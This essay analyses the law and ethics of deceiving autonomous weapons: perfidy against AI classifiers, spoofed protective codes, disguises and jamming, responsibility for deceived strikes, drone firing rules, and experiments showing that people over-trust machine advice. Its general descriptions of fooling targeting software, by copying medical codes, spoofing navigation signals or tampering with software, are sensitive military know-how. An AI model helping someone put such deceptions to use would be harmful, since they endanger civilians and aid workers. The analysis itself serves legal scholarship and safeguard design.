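Article 37 applies only if the deceiver kills, injures or captures somebody. A bomb-maker who dresses as a shepherd to slip past a drone doesn't violate it, but he does if he uses the disguise to walk up to soldiers and shoot them. Other articles prohibit misusing the red cross emblem, even if nobody dies, and wearing the enemy's uniform during an attack.

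Tricking a weapon into attacking its own side is usually a lawful ruse, because the deceiver does not ask anyone to rely on a legal protection. If the Iranian pilots did confuse Kuwait's air defences, they broke no rule. Lawyers have traditionally accepted the use of an enemy's passwords too, and the same reasoning would cover a false IFF reply. A bomber that broadcasts an airliner's code and then attacks is different, because its crew is pretending to be civilian.

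### Can anyone betray a machine's confidence?

In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe a hypothetical convoy on a disputed road. Its vehicles broadcast humanitarian codes, move like a medical evacuation and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. An AI surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, and a second system, which controls the weapons, holds fire. Minutes later the convoy, which has nobody on board, releases attack drones that kill some of the defenders. White, Kwik and Velenczei ask whether the people behind one machine can commit perfidy against another machine.

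Article 37 is hard to apply here because its wording requires the deceiver to invite an adversary's confidence and "lead him to believe" that the law protects someone. The defenders' software calculated that the convoy was probably medical, but no person on their side formed a belief about it. Velenczei notes in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) that lawyers have generally understood belief, confidence and trust to require a conscious mind.

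On the strict reading, then, nobody can commit perfidy by deceiving software alone. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts split over a comparable case in which an attacker kills officials by exploiting security flaws in their pacemakers. Most thought this was perfidy. The others disagreed because "confidence presupposes human involvement", and Price (2020) argues that the minority was right.

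The pacemaker is a weak analogy for the convoy, though, because it has no instructions about the law of war. The defenders had programmed their system to recognise medical vehicles and spare them, as the law requires. Someone could therefore accept Price's conclusion about the pacemaker and still consider the false convoy perfidious.

White, Kwik and Velenczei prefer a functional reading, under which the test is whether the signal caused the other side, human or machine, to act as the duty to protect requires. A system that holds fire because it has classified a convoy as medical has relied on the signal in the only way that matters to the people the signal protects. They add that the strict reading would create a "compliance paradox". The more carefully an army builds its weapons to respect protected signals, the easier those weapons are to exploit. If its enemies could lawfully exploit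 them, the army would have a reason to make its weapons ignore the signals.

The betrayed confidence could also be the commander's. Before launch, the commander ordered the system to spare vehicles that broadcast medical codes, trusting that the enemy would not abuse them. The software only carried out that decision. This account avoids attributing beliefs to a program, and it fits the false convoy well, even if the commander was asleep when the convoy passed. It fits less well if the deceiver uses no recognised signal, because the commander never decided to trust what was broadcast. The Lieber Institute article describes, for example, a vehicle that broadcasts what sounds like random noise but makes the enemy's software report a medical convoy.

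White and his colleagues would still call it perfidy if the deceiver meant to exploit the protection. Relying on intent makes perfidy hard to separate from camouflage. Suppose one tank crew paints a pattern that makes enemy software label its tank a bush, and another crew's pattern produces the label "school bus". Only the bus has civilian protection, but neither crew may know which label its pattern produces. Investigators would have to establish what the crews knew about the enemy's software. A government could also claim that its own software had discovered the trick without anyone intending it, and testing that claim would probably require access to the software and its design records.

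The functional reading better describes what states owe one another, because the rule exists to keep protective signals reliable, and a false code makes them less reliable whether a person or a machine receives it. Convicting an individual on that reading is harder, because the Rome Statute, which makes killing or wounding treacherously a war crime, also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A defence lawyer could make good use of Price's argument. Sean Watts's *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) argues that twentieth-century treaties had already reduced a broad ban on betraying trust to a narrow technical term, somewhat weakening good faith in war. The strict reading would narrow the ban further.

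Even the functional reading covers only deceptions that harm people. Using a fake ambulance to destroy twenty uncrewed drones would not be perfidy, though it might violate the rules on protective emblems. As armies replace soldiers with machines, more abuse of protected signals may therefore fall outside Article 37. The United States and Israel, which have not joined the protocol, also dispute which harms count.

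### Tricking a weapon into killing civilians

Perfidy makes an attacker spare something he could lawfully attack. A person who sends the brother into the courtyard in the bomb-maker's coat is trying to make the attacker kill someone he should spare. Article 37 does not fit this case because the brother is not the deceiver's adversary and nobody has invited the drone's operators to rely on a legal protection.

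An enemy may have strategic reasons to manipulate an autonomous weapon. In a June letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily deployed weapons into harming allied troops or civilians in a country that hosts American forces. The host government might then close its bases or airspace to those forces. The letter cites no case of this happening, and Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk.

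The law is simplest when the deceiver takes over the weapon. Kwik's *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024) treats a hacker who seizes and redirects an autonomous weapon as the attacker, with all of an attacker's duties. A hacker who aims it at civilians has therefore attacked them. It is less clear who controls a weapon when a pattern on a pair of sunglasses makes it briefly misclassify something.

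Not every such pattern should be treated as an attack by its wearer. A soldier might wear the sunglasses only to stop a drone from recognising him, and the drone might then kill somebody else it mistakes for its target. He caused that death in a loose sense, but so does any soldier who takes cover and leaves the enemy to shoot at someone else. The person who dresses the brother as the bomb-maker, however, knows which civilian the drone will probably kill and wants it to happen. Although he never touches the weapon's controls, he is using the attacker's weapon much as the hacker does.

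Several rules could apply to the deceiver. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, which would cover him if a court accepts that the drone's attack counts as his. It also prohibits moving civilians to shield a military objective, which may apply if he sent the brother to draw fire away from the bomb-maker. Under the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through another person, even an innocent one. That person could be the operator who launched the drone, though not the drone itself. If a government uses the deception to kill its own citizen, as some American officials suspected in Yemen, human rights law also applies, and in most countries the killing would be murder.

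Decoys raise a milder version of the problem. A wooden decoy launcher is a lawful ruse, but a defender must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. An army that puts the decoy beside an inhabited farmhouse when an empty field is available may violate that duty. The army could argue that real launchers sometimes stand near farms and that a decoy in a bare field would be unconvincing.

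### Does the trick excuse the attacker?

Under Article 51(8), an enemy's violations, such as using civilians as shields, do not release an attacker from taking every precaution that Article 57 requires, including verifying the target. But an attacker that did everything feasible and was still deceived may have broken no rule.

Verification includes judging how reliable the information is, and in war one of the most common reasons for unreliable information is that somebody wants the attacker to believe it. An attacker therefore has to consider who could have arranged the evidence, as well as how often a sensor errs without anyone interfering. Before the strike that killed al-Shabwani, an obvious check was to ask somebody outside the Yemeni government who else would be at the meeting, though American forces may have had few people to ask.

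Attackers can no longer plausibly claim that no one could have foreseen the deception of recognition software. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, observed that few people had taken the possibility seriously until recently, and that maturing techniques were changing this. American policy has covered it explicitly since at least January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, lists spoofing, jamming and decoys among the causes of a weapon's failure. It requires designs that resist tampering and realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Senior officials must check that such tests have taken place before a new kind of autonomous weapon enters service, although the deputy defence secretary can waive their review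 when the military need is urgent.

A deceived commander could fairly object that everyone knows enemies lie. If general foreseeability were enough for blame, no deceived attacker would ever have an excuse, and an enemy could shift the blame to the attacker by inventing a cleverer trick. Blame should instead depend on whether a feasible test or check would probably have exposed the weakness. Engineers can easily test how their software responds to the target's relatives, borrowed coats or a copied code, but they can't test it against a pattern that nobody has invented.

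Tests are also weaker evidence about tricks than about accidents. Suppose engineers show a drone 300 disguises and none of them fools it. If the disguises were a random sample of those it would meet, the engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% would succeed, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. But an enemy chooses disguises deliberately and may pick one because it was not in the test. Even so, a commander whose drone passed has a much better defence than one whose drone nobody tested. If nobody had tested the drone that killed the brother against lookalikes, it would be hard to call his death an honest accident.

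The directive aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which it defines as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This clearly covers a drone that mistakes the brother for the bomb-maker. It is less clear whether it covers a case where someone has put the brother's photograph in the bomb-maker's file. The operator intended to kill the bomb-maker, but also intended to kill the man in the photograph, and the drone killed that man. The directive also allows some risk, since minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels".

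These safeguards may have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, as part of an effort to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending on 24 July, and the deadline fell in early September. Gallego had asked how the Pentagon would balance speed against the danger of manipulation. Shorter testing would weaken an attacker's excuse that it was deceived, because the first checks cut might be the ones that would have exposed the deception.

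### Commander, state, developer and deceiver

Several people can be responsible for the same death, and blaming the deceiver does not reduce anyone else's share.

The commander is responsible for launching a particular weapon in a particular place, given the evidence available at the time. The doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes commanders for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, is of little use because a drone cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to examine the commander's own choices, such as ignoring a report that the enemy had begun copying aid organisations' codes.

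The state's responsibility is wider. Under Article 91 of the protocol, it answers for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations even if no court convicts anybody. This matters when the failure is spread across several offices. One office may have bought the software, another approved the tests, a third compiled the file and a fourth launched the drone, each reasonably assuming somebody else had considered deception.

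Developers know the most about how their own software can be fooled, but they are the hardest to hold legally responsible. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of the victims sued the United States and several companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, partly because allowing such claims against contractors would interfere with the conduct of combat. A government that wants developers to disclose weaknesses therefore has to require this in its contracts.

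NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed defence official who said that responsibility rests with the operator and chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official is right about software but leaves out the people who wrote and tested it. The official also said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The published text does not support this, since it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons. NATO's principles for military AI, which The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares with national policies, promise "clear human responsibility". If a weapon were deceived, it would become clear whether anyone had decided in advance which human is responsible.

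The deceiver may be guilty of perfidy or murder, or may have broken no law. If an army places a lawful decoy in an empty field and the attacker's drone hits a passing farmer instead, the attacker is mainly responsible. If someone sends the brother to die, the deceiver bears more of the moral blame, but the attacker may still have skipped a feasible check. Establishing whether it did requires records, and a Senate bill that NOTUS described in June would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

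### A drilling rig or a rocket launcher?

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers in a ten-by-ten-kilometre area within the next hour. The drone finds a parked truck with a long folded frame on its back. Its software estimates a 98% probability that the truck is a launcher, above the 95% threshold that applied in the courtyard. But the truck is broadcasting a code that an aid organisation uses for its vehicles. It could be a launcher whose crew has copied the code, or a well-drilling rig.

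If 80% of the organisation's rigs broadcast the code and only 2% of launcher crews copy it, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.025. The probability that the truck is a launcher falls from 98% to 55%, so the drone should hold fire. If 20% of launcher crews copy the code, the probability is 92%, which is still too low. If half of them do, it is 97%, and a drone that followed only this calculation would attack. About three in every hundred such trucks it destroyed would be drilling rigs. Each crew that copies the code makes the real aid workers less safe, and the ban on perfidy exists to prevent this harm.

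The commander can prevent this by forbidding the drone to attack while a protected signal is present, however high the score, unless a person authorises it. Article 57 supports such a rule because it requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. A code that anyone can copy doesn't make this apparent, but it is a strong reason to check. Under this rule, some launchers will escape attack by using the protected signal falsely.

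The right response also depends on the kind of order the drone has been given. Under the American standing rules of engagement, whose public version dates from 2005, a senior authority can declare an enemy force hostile. Troops may then attack its members on sight. They may generally fire on anyone else only in self-defence, in response to a hostile act, such as shooting, or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning an imminent threat of force.

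If the commander has declared the enemy's rocket units hostile, the drone needs no reason to attack the truck beyond its belonging to one of them. An enemy who can make a drilling rig look like a rocket launcher can therefore get the rig's crew killed while they sleep. An order to attack only in response to threatening conduct would protect the crew, because a parked rig threatens nobody. But it would also protect a real launcher until it raised its tubes, and some launchers can fire forty rockets in about twenty seconds.

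Conduct is usually harder to fake than appearance. A truck that launches rockets is a launcher, whatever code it broadcasts. Hostile intent is easier to manipulate because it depends on interpretation. Someone could tell a frightened driver to speed towards a checkpoint, or fire a rocket from behind the drilling rig so that the drone attributes the launch to the rig. To avoid that mistake, the drone must have tracked the rocket back to this truck, not just to this field.

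A sensible order for an area where aid workers operate would combine the two approaches. The drone could attack a launcher on sight if nothing contradicted the identification. If something did, it could attack only if the truck's crew committed a hostile act or an authorised person approved the strike.

### Who may approve the attack after a contradiction?

That person should be an officer who could have approved the truck as a new target if soldiers had found it themselves. Permission to launch the drone is not enough, because whoever gave it had not seen this truck or known about the code. The officer also has to judge the contradiction, which a screen showing only "launcher, 98%" would hide.

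New evidence should come from something the truck's crew could not have arranged. Finding the code in the aid organisation's register would add little, since a cheating crew would have copied a registered code. It would be much better to phone the organisation and ask whether it has a rig in that field. If the organisation is reliable and says no, the officer may reasonably conclude that the crew is cheating. If nobody answers, the contradiction remains.

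Troops acting in self-defence do not have to establish who their attacker is, or whether he belongs to a declared hostile force. They still need good grounds for believing that this person or vehicle is attacking them, and they may use only as much force as they need to stop the attack. If the truck starts firing at a friendly base, the drone does not need to establish whether the truck belongs to rebels or the regular army.

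The case for the lower requirement is weaker when the vehicle under fire is uncrewed, but American policy allows weapons to defend uncrewed vehicles. Directive 3000.09 exempts such weapons from senior review only if an operator supervises them and they attack equipment, not people. In a town, a commander could reasonably be stricter and order a drone to leave if it comes under fire.

Permission to act in self-defence should also end when the threat ends. Otherwise, defenders could attack friendly aircraft after a brief raid is over, as may have happened in Kuwait. A weapon that lowers its requirements for firing after an attack needs a rule for raising them again, such as a fixed number of minutes without another hostile act.

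### When does permission lapse?

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive leaves the limits to the people using the weapon. A 2021 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Sari cites, left open how long a legal assessment remains valid after somebody activates an autonomous weapon.

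Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then look for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Under the directive, a formation counts as a specific group that an operator can select, but a type of tank does not. If the swarm starts hunting any tank of that type, it has arguably changed from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one in mid-flight.

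One reason to let permission lapse is that the area where a tank could be grows quickly. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 560 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the area is four times as large and contains many more vehicles that the operator never saw. Continuous tracking avoids this problem, but once tracking breaks, the swarm should have to identify each tank again, under an order that covers tanks it finds by itself.

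For the drone that found the truck, the orders could look like this.

| What happens | What the drone does | Who can restore permission |
|---|---|---|
| The truck broadcasts a protected code | Holds fire and keeps watching | An officer who could approve it as a new target |
| The drone loses sight of the truck | Treats any truck it finds next as a new candidate | No one needs to, if the new truck passes every check |
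| The hour ends or the drone leaves its area | Ends the mission | The commander who set the limits |
| The drone detects possible tampering | Disarms itself | Nobody, until engineers have inspected it |

The rule on tampering is stricter because tampering may affect more than one piece of evidence. The camera's results, the threshold and the veto may all be wrong if someone has altered the drone's software. The weapon can't reliably check itself with a program that an intruder may have changed, so its designers need a separate safeguard that can disarm it.

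Deception can affect the other limits too. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals could make a drone calculate that it is still inside its area when it has drifted over a town. An internal clock is harder to interfere with from outside, so a short time limit is a useful backup. The ICRC wants new international rules to limit how long, how widely and in what situations autonomous weapons may operate. The rules would also require effective supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon or, where necessary, make it destroy or neutralise itself.

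The hardest case is a drone that detects the aid organisation's code and cannot reach its operator. The directive gives a drone that cannot stay within its limits two choices, and only ending the attack is possible without a radio link. Whether a contradictory signal triggers this rule is less clear, because the directive does not mention such signals. A commander can remove the doubt by making the absence of a protected signal one of the limits. The drone would then hold fire, keep watching in case the link returns, and end the attack when its hour runs out.

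An enemy could exploit this by copying the code and jamming the link, which might save a launcher that later fires at a city. Some commanders will want the drone to attack by default when the link is down. But then an enemy could choose whom the drone killed by jamming the link and parking a drilling rig where the drone would detect it. Holding fire lets the enemy protect some of its launchers, but firing by default would also let it turn the drone on civilians.

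## Does a human check solve the problem, or should weapons not select people at all?

When a drone refers a doubtful match to an officer, the check is useful only if the officer is much more likely to approve a correct match than a false one. In experiments, people often go along with a machine that is wrong, especially when they are unsure themselves. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people, but some lawyers would let a machine act alone once it recognises people better than a person can.

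### Two operations that depend on a face

Rosenzweig and Pacholska compare two operations. In the first, commanders send an elite unit to kill a particular person. A drone scans the area and recognises the target's face, and the unit's commander gives the order to attack. In the second, an armed drone is sent to kill a particular woman when she is alone in a secluded place. It finds her, recognises her face and kills her. Rosenzweig and Pacholska assume that both targets are lawful, that they urgently need to be stopped, that only killing would stop them and that the danger to bystanders is not excessive, so only the identification is in doubt.

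If the soldiers in the first operation attack as soon as the drone reports a match, Rosenzweig and Pacholska treat the two operations as legally the same. The soldiers are a safeguard only if they can check the match and do so. Another person could also check the comparison before the result reaches the unit. Either check slows the attack. Rosenzweig and Pacholska also wonder whether exhausted soldiers under fire would do better than software that doesn't get tired.

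Their answer depends partly on whether the software beats human accuracy at recognising faces, which they put at 97.53%.

### What the 97.53% measures

Rosenzweig and Pacholska took their figure for human accuracy from a 2017 trade report, Biometric Update's *Ping An Technology developing AI face recognition technology with record results*. According to the report, software from Ping An, a Chinese company, had scored 99.6% on the public photograph collection Labeled Faces in the Wild, compared with 97.53% for "human eye recognition".

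The human figure comes from an experiment published in 2009. Researchers showed 6,000 pairs of photographs from the same collection to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked whether each pair showed the same person or two different people. Ten people judged each pair, and their averaged answers were right 99.20% of the time with the original photographs. Accuracy fell to 97.53% when the researchers blacked out almost everything except the face.

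So the number measures the pooled judgment of ten people looking at ordinary photographs, many of them news pictures of public figures, not that of one tired analyst judging a small, blurred face seen from above.

The researchers also tried the reverse, blacking out the face and leaving the rest. People were still right 94.27% of the time, using only cues such as hair, clothing and background. This is encouraging for a human check, because a person watching the courtyard would notice much more than a face. But the background could mislead an observer if the bomb-maker's brother were standing at the bomb-maker's door, and anyone who wanted the brother dead could give him a coat like the bomb-maker's.

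*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more relevant test. The researchers showed 320 pairs of mugshots to 100 untrained students and university employees. One picture in each pair was sharp, and the other had been shrunk until only 5 to 30 pixels separated the pupils. They chose hard pairs, either different men whom software scored as similar or pictures of the same man that it scored as dissimilar. They then gave the same pairs to a face recognition program.

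| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | People's average certainty | Software correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

At 10 pixels, people did no better than chance but were almost as certain as before. At 5 pixels they did worse than chance, probably in part because "unsure" could not count as correct. Training helps only when the image shows enough detail. In an earlier test that Merino and colleagues describe, forensic experts were right 94% to 99% of the time on the best images and 45% to 54% of the time on the worst.

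The results make the software look better than it is, because shrinking a frontal mugshot on a computer doesn't reproduce a steep camera angle or turbulent air. FarSight did far worse on real long-range video. Still, this comparison gives no reason to expect an analyst to correct a bad face match by looking at the same image.

In the courtyard, the difference between these accuracy figures determines whether an analyst's approval raises the probability of a correct match above the 95% firing threshold. Before the check, the drone's match has a 44% chance of being right. If an analyst is right 97.53% of the time, whether or not the man is the bomb-maker, approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.9753 / 0.0247, or about 39, and raises the probability to 97%. At 30 pixels, though, Merino's participants recognised 64.1% of the same-person pairs and correctly rejected 68.2% of the others. Their approval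 would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raise the probability to only 61%. At 10 pixels, it would reach 45%. The true probabilities may be somewhat higher, because some of the errors were "unsure" answers rather than mistaken approvals, but they would probably still be far below 95%.

### When every input agreed

People also make mistakes when they have much richer evidence than a photograph. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in August 2009 in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. A platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours, and intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

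Three sources had agreed, but they may not have been independent. The intercepts could have been right that fighters were nearby without showing who was moving at that spot. Men who had just heard that the enemy was closing in would also have expected to see the enemy.

Ramos thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine make the decision. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that a soldier works out which from behaviour and context, while AI only computes and does not judge.

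The story is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a human misjudged despite having every advantage. It better supports Ramos's other suggestion, that a machine should look for reasons not to fire. Ramos also immediately told a commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, which nobody at the scene could say after an autonomous attack.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

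Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or allies. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

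The robot's advice was random, so it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. When it introduced itself, it told them it could make mistakes. In the first experiment, with 135 people at a university, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%.

Following the robot made participants less accurate. In the first experiment, their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers were right 53.8% of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Participants' initial answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong.

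Whether the robot looked human made little difference. A plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box still changed people's minds 65.1% of the time. Participants' initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, it averaged 66 out of 100 among those who kept their answer and 49 among those who changed it. An officer who is given the doubtful cases may therefore be the most likely to defer to a machine.

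Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce real military procedures in their experiment, and few soldiers identify targets by remembering a symbol they saw for less than a second. Participants never learned whether their earlier answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. This lack of feedback is realistic, though, because an analyst may never find out who died in a strike.

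Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on aircraft identification, published in 2024, used a much larger sample and a task somewhat closer to military work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its design. In 2022, 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could compare its wings and tail with a guide, but part of the picture was obscured. After answering, they usually received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, described as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

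People in the full sample changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser was well tested. Over-reliance on the algorithm also varied with experience. The pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate their understanding. A short introductory course could therefore increase operators' over-reliance if it gave them confidence in the software without teaching them how it fails.

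In 2025, Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the comparison group. They also responded to how well the adviser had been tested, which is what should matter, and hardly distinguished between algorithms and human analysts. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The comparison group reacted about equally to all the advisers.

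Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. It may, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, who were close to guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the public was exposed to AI during that time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a West Point course makes officers good at catching a machine's errors.

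In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, the matched public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9% of trials. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 58% and 67% in the drone experiments, because it appears to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the participant, who then had nothing to change. Participants could also still see the evidence, whereas Holbrook's had to rely on memory, and people probably resist bad advice better when they can check it.

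People can also reject good advice. When the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, and the crew overrode it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants were suspicious of a robot's moral advice. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. But someone who rejects a computer's opinion on whether a killing is right might still accept its identification of the target, which would endanger the bomb-maker's brother if the computer mistook him for the bomb-maker.

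### Somalia before and after Maven

Laboratory studies can't show what happens when people use such software in war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026), an analysis for Airwars and *The Intercept*, examined American strikes in Somalia, where US forces began using Project Maven's software in December 2017. This early version of Maven used computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone video. It didn't attack anything, so the case is about people acting on a machine's detections.

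The analysis compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Intercept* version, reports that alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

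Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike. If Maven contributed, it could have done so by finding more targets, worse ones, or both.

But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without Maven.

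To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes in the same months that didn't, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. *The Intercept* itself says that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The analysis does support the narrower claim that there is no public evidence that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer. Palantir, which took over much of the project after Google withdrew, told the reporters that its technology protects civilians, but these figures don't support that claim.

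An attack during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, shows more clearly how a machine's detection can lead to a human decision. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it. Shabibi reports no sign that anyone identified the occupants before the helicopters fired.

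### What a useful check needs

The courtyard case shows how accurate a human check has to be. Firing requires a probability of about 95% that the man is the bomb-maker, or odds of 20 to 1. The drone's match gives odds of about 0.79 to 1, so the officer's approval must multiply the odds by about 25. An officer who approves 95% of correct matches can approve no more than about 3.7% of false ones. An officer who approved every correct match and three in five false ones would raise the probability only from 44% to 57%.

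To reach 3.7%, the officer will need independent evidence, such as a photograph of the brother or a telephone call to someone who knows both men. The timing of the machine's recommendation also matters. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see it, or showing it only when they ask. In a study about planning healthy meals, similar measures reduced excessive trust in AI. An officer could write down what the image shows before learning that the drone has recognised the bomb-maker.

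This takes time, which commanders often say they don't have. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. Cutting staff this way can reduce checking, but it doesn't have to. If a headquarters attacks 1,000 targets a day, as US forces did at the start of the war with Iran, giving each target ten minutes of one person's attention takes about 167 hours. Fourteen people working twelve-hour shifts could do it. When targets are known in advance, a lack of time often results from a decision about staffing. But adding analysts doesn't create more time to check a person who is about to move.

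The officer must also be free to refuse. If refusing requires proof that the man is innocent, the officer will approve most doubtful matches, because proof is seldom available. An unresolved doubt should be enough to refuse, and silence should count as a refusal. A drone that attacks unless someone objects within thirty seconds would attack even if the officer was distracted or the radio was jammed.

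Armed forces could test whether a check works by mixing known false matches into the officers' ordinary work during training. If a team saw 80 of them and approved none, commanders could be about 95% confident that it would approve fewer than 3.7% of similar cases. Because the result would apply only to similar cases, the test would have to include false matches caused by brothers, borrowed coats and old photographs. If a team approved half of the false matches, the army could not rely on its check as a safeguard.

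### Could a machine act alone once it is better than people?

Rosenzweig and Pacholska think a person in the loop is probably the only safeguard available today against unreliable face recognition. But they see "no logical reason" to prefer human confirmation once software outperforms people even in poor field conditions. The drone in their second operation could then kill its target by itself. It could also identify the people with her and attack them if they were lawful targets, but not if any of them were civilians or it couldn't tell who they were.

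This argument is reasonable if the analyst and the software do the same job. If the analyst only compares two faces, and software does that better, the analyst may add little but delay. In Merino's test on shrunken mugshots, software already outperformed untrained people at every size but the smallest.

However, a weapon that identifies people more accurately than a person does must still meet the required level of certainty. At 5 pixels, people did better than the software, but neither was accurate enough to decide whom to kill. Being more accurate than a person who is right half the time is a very low standard. The comparison also leaves out an officer's ability to telephone the town or ask why a wanted man would be walking slowly behind a flock of sheep. To make the officer unnecessary, software would have to do better than an officer who had taken those steps.

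### Should weapons be allowed to target people?

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons. The ban would prohibit both the courtyard drone and Rosenzweig and Pacholska's second operation, however accurate the software became. A weapon that targets rocket launchers could remain legal under strict limits, although its attacks would also kill the crews.

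That difference makes more sense in terms of what the machine has to recognise, though it can look arbitrary to the crew. A machine that targets people has to recognise when someone is surrendering, which it doesn't have to do with a launcher.

A ban would also be easier to follow than an accuracy standard. Governments could argue for years about whether a drone recognises faces well enough, and an enemy could not access the tests. But a ban would be hard to verify, because a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. Inspectors would sometimes have physical evidence, such as the missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia, but usually only after an attack.

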